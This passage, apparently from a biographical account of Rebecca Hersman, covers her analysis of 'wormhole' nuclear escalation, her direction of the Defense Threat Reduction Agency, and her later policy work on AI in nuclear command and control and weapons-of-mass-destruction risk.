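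Hersman's team did not think governments could solve the problem by separating nuclear systems from conventional ones again, because too many platforms already do both jobs. The team recommended that technical specialists train with policymakers, and conventional planners with nuclear planners, before a crisis. It also recommended that the United States talk to allies and possible enemies about which kinds of surveillance they would find threatening.

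### Wormhole escalation

Four months later, Hersman (2020) widened the argument beyond surveillance in *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age*. In 1965 the strategist Herman Kahn had described escalation as a ladder with 44 rungs, from a minor crisis to all-out nuclear war. The image suggests that both sides know which rung they are on and that each will respond to the other roughly in proportion. Hersman thought new technology and more nuclear powers had made the image misleading.

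She proposed a different image, the wormhole, which in physics and science fiction is a theoretical shortcut between two distant regions of space-time. In *wormhole escalation*, a conflict jumps suddenly from a low level to the strategic level, skipping the steps in between. The states involved may not intend the jump or see it coming.

Hersman also questioned a Cold War idea called the stability-instability paradox. The idea is that if two countries can each survive a nuclear attack and retaliate, neither wants a nuclear war, so both may feel safe enough to fight smaller ones. The superpowers did this largely through proxies, away from each other's territory. She doubted that small conflicts would stay small when the fighting was digital and took place inside the opponent's own society.

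Disinformation is her main example. A convincing fake could push leaders into acting before anyone exposes it. Leaders might also act on a story they know is false because the public believes it. Many contradictory stories could also slow a government down. After the Salisbury poisoning of 2018, researchers at King's College London counted 138 contradictory narratives in two Russian state media outlets within four weeks. Countries have no shared understanding of how serious such attacks are, so a government might respond to one much more forcefully than the attacker expected.

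Hersman gave special attention to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and systems through which leaders get warning of an attack and order or withhold nuclear use. She pointed to "front-door" attacks, a different threat from the hacking that had mostly worried experts. In these attacks, an adversary leaves the system alone and persuades the public that it, or the people in charge of it, are unreliable. Secrecy protects NC3 from spies but does little against such attacks, because a public that knows almost nothing about how the system works has no easy way to recognize a lie about it.

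Dual-use weapons and sensors create a shortcut higher up the escalation scale. China's DF-26 missile can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead. If China attacked American early-warning satellites to help its conventional missiles get through, it would also damage America's ability to detect a nuclear attack, and American leaders might assume one was coming. Hersman drew here on the nuclear policy scholar James Acton, who calls this danger "misinterpreted warning".

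With nine nuclear powers, there are also more ways for a crisis to escalate. A small country such as North Korea or Israel may have too little territory to absorb a first strike and still hit back, so it has more reason to strike first in a crisis. Others may take risks because they expect a larger power to rescue them. During the 1999 Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan, Pakistan's prime minister insisted on meeting President Clinton, and the United States helped end the fighting. Hersman thought such rescues were worth making, but feared countries would come to count on them and drag the United States into a nuclear crisis it had not started.

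Together, these arguments led her to a new paradox. As rivals compete through disinformation and other means short of war, the risk of conventional war between them may fall while the risk of a sudden nuclear crisis rises.

### Her proposals, and the place of AI

Hersman repeated some of the earlier study's recommendations, such as realistic exercises for senior leaders and broader talks between rivals. She also wanted governments to prepare the public for disinformation and to negotiate norms for cyber and information warfare.

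She thought only agreed limits could close the wormholes, and that arms control would therefore become more valuable, provided it became more flexible. She favored a proposal by the scholar Heather Williams for agreements in which each side limits different things instead of matching weapon for weapon. Where countries would not accept inspectors, she suggested that analysis of public sources could help check compliance, if experts could establish that the material was authentic. She expected adversaries to use deepfakes, blackmail and stolen personal information against negotiators and inspectors.

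Hersman predicted that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, would almost inevitably expire in February 2021, but the two countries extended it for five years.

Hersman expected AI to play a supporting role by producing better deepfakes, aiming propaganda at particular groups, such as communities near sensitive military sites, and sorting sensor data faster. She worried mainly about how AI would affect the information reaching leaders and the public, and much less about machines making decisions about nuclear weapons.

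### Does technology drive escalation?

None of the crises Hersman described went through a wormhole. The one between India and Pakistan in February 2019 comes closest. Disinformation was widespread, and the two countries disagreed afterward about whether India had shot down a Pakistani F-16. But the military events followed a fairly ordinary sequence: a bombing that killed 40 Indian paramilitaries, an Indian airstrike, a Pakistani response, an air battle and then a halt. False stories may have helped to end the crisis, since each government could tell its own people that it had won. Hersman recognized this but thought peace on those terms might be only "borrowed time".

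Other scholars have questioned whether technology causes escalation. In *Emerging Technology and Intra-War Escalation Risks* (2019), Caitlin Talmadge concluded from Cold War evidence that new technology is sometimes necessary for escalation but rarely sufficient, and that leaders' aims and strategies matter more. She and Hersman disagree less than this suggests, since Hersman listed great-power competition among the causes of wormholes and cited Talmadge's earlier work on how a conventional war with the United States might push China toward nuclear use.

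Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) more directly challenges the example of State A and State B. In his wargames, players reacted less forcefully to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. The Iranian case fits his finding, since the United States did not strike after losing an expensive drone. Hersman's team could answer that Iran had no nuclear weapons, and that an aircraft tracking a small country's nuclear missiles is frightening because of what it might find, whether or not it has a crew.

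The argument about dual-use systems is the strongest part of Hersman's case. If one satellite serves both conventional and nuclear missions, an attack on it affects both, whatever the attacker intended. The argument about disinformation is weaker because it depends on leaders treating an online campaign as grounds for a nuclear confrontation. The Salisbury case is some evidence against it, since Britain, a nuclear power, and its allies responded by imposing sanctions and expelling more than 150 diplomats.

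## Directing the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and the move to AI governance

In April 2022 Hersman left CSIS to direct DTRA, whose engineers had helped develop the machines on the *Cape Ray*. The Pentagon had created the agency on October 1, 1998, by merging several offices. One studied the effects of nuclear weapons and traced its history to the Manhattan Project, another carried out treaty inspections, and a third managed CTR. DTRA is a defense agency, so it serves the whole department instead of one military service. It is also a combat support agency, so it has to help commanders during operations. DTRA's *Research & Development Overview* (2023) lists nuclear support, treaty work and help for partner countries under the first role, and developing and fielding equipment against WMD under the second.

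DTRA helps keep American nuclear weapons safe, secure and ready, and it trains inspectors for arms control treaties. Abroad, it carries out CTR, which Hersman called a "centerpiece" of the agency in an interview with Federal News Network in 2023, DTRA's 25th year. She said the research directorate was about the largest part of the agency by funding and awarded roughly $1 billion a year in grants and contracts. DTRA also places staff inside the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations by region or function. Those staff can consult the agency's scientists at home about problems a command cannot solve itself, an arrangement the Pentagon calls "reachback".

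When the United States sent troops to West Africa to help during the 2014 Ebola epidemic, Transportation Command, which moves American forces and their patients, needed a way to fly a group of infected people home without infecting the crew. DTRA managed the design, testing, contracting and production of a sealed unit that fits inside a military cargo plane and holds eight patients lying down or 12 sitting. A company in St. Louis got the contract to build 25 units. Crews first used one on a real mission in 2020, for patients with COVID-19.

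Hersman spoke of the "valley of death" between research and a product that troops can use, a stage many inventions never get past. She said DTRA worked mainly on the early stages, research and testing. A military service often takes over after that. For example, DTRA funded and tested a 30,000-pound bomb for destroying deeply buried targets, then handed it to the Air Force in February 2010. American bombers dropped it on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, a few months after Hersman left the agency.

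### Taking over during a war

Hersman took the oath at a ceremony in the Pentagon, and DTRA (2022) announced her appointment on April 12. The Defense Department fills the director's post without Senate confirmation, and Hersman held it as a member of the Senior Executive Service, the top level of the civil service. Rhys Williams had been acting director for the previous 15 months, through a change of administration, the pandemic and the withdrawal from Afghanistan.

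Russia had begun its full-scale invasion of Ukraine less than seven weeks before the announcement, and American officials were warning that Russia might use chemical, biological or even nuclear weapons. On April 1, the Pentagon's leaders for countering WMD told a House subcommittee that the threat could be a "wake-up call" about the importance of their work, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Threat of Russian Chemical Weapons is ‘Wake-up Call’ on WMDs*.

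### What she wanted the agency to do

DTRA's *Director's Strategic Intent 2022-2027* (2022), which Hersman signed that September, gives the fullest account of her plans. The agency had already announced a strategy for the same years in *Battling Emerging Threats* (2021), six months before she arrived.

Hersman ranked China first among the threats, followed by Russia, then North Korea and Iran, and finally terrorists and other nonstate groups. She was following the department's National Defense Strategy, though a major war had been under way in Europe for seven months. She called Russia an "acute" threat and China the "pacing challenge", the Pentagon's term for the rival against which it measures its own forces.

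She had more freedom to decide how the agency worked. She complained that its directorates worked in isolation from one another, and she wanted them to plan together against one adversary at a time, beginning with China. Managers would also compare spending across the agency to see where it reduced the most risk. A research project and a training program abroad would then compete for money on the same terms, which is difficult to arrange in an organization formed from several others.

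Four "director's initiatives" come closest to Hersman's own earlier work:

- **Arms control.** With existing agreements in rapid decline, staff would develop new ways to verify limits on weapons, and would look at norms and other arrangements that do not need a treaty, including in space.
- **Crises.** The agency would train for the use of WMD by another state, including limited nuclear use.
- **Information.** DTRA would help the government identify who was behind WMD attacks and disinformation campaigns, and prepare its own staff to deal with false claims about their work.
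- **Workforce.** Managers would forecast which skills the agency needed and improve how it recruited and kept technical staff.

She seems to have brought these concerns from CSIS, although the Pentagon's nuclear review that year raised some of them too. The document mentions AI mainly as a tool for finding data and speeding up the agency's decisions.

She gave the initiatives about a year to produce results. Under a February 2024 revision of the document, DTRA would transfer its intelligence resources and legal authorities to the Defense Intelligence Agency. In 2022, Hersman had described DTRA as part of the Pentagon's intelligence system. The general framework remained after she left, and DTRA still introduces its priorities with the words that open her 2022 foreword, "Deter. Prevent. Prevail."

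### Ukraine and the laboratories

Ukraine had been a CTR partner for years before the invasion. Hersman told Federal News Network that Russia was well armed with WMD capabilities, and that part of DTRA's job was to make sure the Ukrainians had the support they needed. She did not name equipment or amounts. She explained that the agency could move quickly because CTR's funding leaves room for emergencies and DTRA already had contracts written to let it send help to new places at short notice. The same flexibility had helped her pay for the *Cape Ray* in 2014.

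She also wanted partner countries to be able to investigate a chemical or biological attack and identify who was responsible. This was the main focus of *Restoring Restraint*, her 2018 report with William Pittinos.

DTRA became a target of Russian accusations. For years CTR had helped Ukrainian laboratories secure dangerous pathogens and detect outbreaks. In March 2022 Russia told the UN Security Council that the United States was using such laboratories to develop biological weapons. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, replied that the UN knew of no biological weapons program in Ukraine. That November Russia asked the council to set up an investigation, and only China voted with it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

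In the interview, Hersman called the program "entirely benign" and said it focused on public health. She said Russian actors had targeted it with cyber intrusions and tried to suggest it was hiding something. Her denial is weak evidence by itself, since she ran the accused agency. But the UN's answer supports her, and Russia failed to persuade most of the council even to investigate.

She responded by planning an information resiliency office, which would help partners trust DTRA's data and teach people how to keep information safe. She wanted the agency to answer such attacks by being "transparent, public, open". She had made a similar point about the limits of secrecy in her 2020 article on wormhole escalation. Openness was unlikely to change Russia's position, but it could reassure governments deciding whether to let DTRA into their laboratories.

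### The size of the job

The Department of War biography credits Hersman with leading more than 2,200 people in over 50 countries and managing more than $2.4 billion. These figures, which her later employers repeat, describe the size of the agency rather than what she achieved there.

The staff number is correct, as DTRA has about 1,400 civilians and 800 service members. But most work at its headquarters at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, and only about 15 percent are based abroad, in around a dozen countries. The figure of 50 countries probably includes every country where the agency has projects.

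The size of DTRA's budget is less clear. For fiscal year 2023 the agency requested a base budget of about $2.0 billion, including $998 million for operations and maintenance, $654 million for research and $342 million for CTR. The higher total may include research on chemical and biological defense, which DTRA manages but the Pentagon budgets separately. That would also explain how the research directorate could award $1 billion a year when the agency had requested much less for research.

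Hersman left DTRA in January 2025, the month Donald Trump returned to office. Andrew Walter, another member of the Senior Executive Service, now directs the agency.

### From weapons to AI

Hersman then joined GovAI as a senior research scholar. According to GovAI, she is also an independent consultant and is on the adjunct staff of RAND and the Institute for Defense Analyses, two nonprofit research organizations that do a lot of work for the Pentagon. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, lists her as a distinguished fellow in proliferation and nuclear policy.

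Hersman's main public role in AI policy is with a project on AI and nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank in California, runs the project with money from the foundation Longview Philanthropy. She sits on its executive committee and chairs its working group on global perspectives.

AI could help at any step from the first warning of an attack to the order to respond. Few people want a machine to make the final decision, and in November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. But the person making that decision still depends on every earlier step.

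IST's *Meet the Executive Committee Members, Working Group Co-Chairs, and Working Group Experts* (2026) names three ways AI could make nuclear war more likely, especially if some nuclear powers adopt it faster than others. AI could shorten the time leaders have to decide, because a country that expects its rival to act at machine speed may feel it must do the same. Operators could trust a system's output too readily, a tendency known as automation bias. AI could also threaten a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, for example by making its hidden missiles easier to find.

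IST began with a workshop in April 2025. According to IST's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025), the participants concluded that a lack of human control, transparency and shared definitions would increase the risk of miscalculation. They wanted war games designed to test AI decision tools under pressure. They also found no credible way to certify and verify AI in any military system, let alone a nuclear one. Scenarios in IST's *AI NC3 and Strategic Stability Risks and Opportunities* (2025) vary how far countries build AI into NC3 and what international rules exist for it.

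IST says that several countries are adopting AI in NC3 at an accelerating pace. This is hard to check because governments keep most details of these systems secret. The workshop concluded that experts needed to do substantial work just to understand the scope and scale of adoption.

The project has four working groups, which cover competition between countries, global perspectives, technical development, and norms and governance. The executive committee reviews their research and takes the recommendations to senior officials. Its members include Robert Kehler, a retired general who once led Strategic Command; Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI center; and Malo Bourgon, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. The committee met online in November 2025 and in San Francisco in April 2026.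 On May 11, Hersman spoke in Washington at a session for the whole project with 83 participants. IST planned to deliver its final recommendations by late 2026.

Hersman's working group could address a weakness in her 2019 exercises at CSIS, where all the players represented the United States. The new group includes Feroz Khan, a former Pakistani army officer who writes about his country's nuclear program; Manpreet Sethi, an Indian nuclear scholar; and Tong Zhao, an expert on Chinese nuclear policy. They know much more about how officials in those countries think than a group of Americans would, though they do not speak for their governments.

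### Her own statements on AI

Hersman's role in the project does not mean that she agrees with all of IST's warnings. Her views are clearer in work she has signed. In *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) argue that the Department of War is adopting AI quickly and has to take account of how AI is changing the risks from these weapons. The paper, which RAND published in April, draws on five workshops that brought together experts on AI safety and on deterring WMD, two groups that rarely work together.

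Hersman and her co-authors think AI could improve how governments detect attacks, make decisions and respond to crises, but could also help governments and nonstate groups develop more sophisticated weapons. They say this makes it harder to judge whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, and whether a new capability will start an arms race. They are particularly concerned about competition between the United States and China, and want government, industry and researchers to work together.

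The paper sets out a research agenda, so it mainly identifies questions rather than answering them. The most disputed is how much AI helps someone who wants to build a weapon. Even with good instructions, that person would still need things like nuclear material, laboratory skills or a reliable way to spread a pathogen. The answer may also differ between a state with trained scientists and a small group without them.

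Even so, AI is more central to Hersman's thinking than it was in 2020, when she gave it only a supporting role. In the RAND paper, AI can change what weapons people are able to make.

The same questions came up at a conference that the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) held that month at Asilomar, a California site known for a 1975 meeting on the safety of genetic engineering. CNS (2026) reported more than 100 participants, including people from leading AI companies and the national laboratories. The agenda, CNS's *Silicon, Swords, and Ploughshares* (2026), lists Hersman on the opening panel. The organizers asked the panelists how far AI had lowered the technical barriers to nuclear and biological weapons, and whether a nonstate group could use it to trick a nuclear power into launching an attack. They also asked about benefits, such as using AI to verify arms control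 agreements. The program also included Andrew Reddie, who wrote *Under the Nuclear Shadow* with Hersman, and James Acton, whose work she had drawn on in her article on wormholes.

Hersman made her most specific proposal that summer in War on the Rocks, a national security website, where she argued that the United States should create an AI Threat Fusion Center. In *The Case for the Creation of an AI Threat Fusion Center* (Hersman and Wiley, 2026), she discussed the idea on the site's podcast with its host, Nicole Wiley. Threats from people who misuse AI may become more sophisticated as AI systems do, and Hersman thinks the center would justify its upfront cost in the long run.

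In American government, a fusion center is an office where people from different agencies combine what they know about a threat. This approach could help with AI, where a company may notice a user asking suspicious questions, an intelligence agency may know who that user is, and a weapons scientist may be the only person who can tell whether the questions are dangerous.

The proposal resembles the permanent elimination headquarters that Hersman and Koca wanted after Iraq. An AI center could be just as short of people, and it would struggle if companies and intelligence agencies were unwilling to share what they knew.
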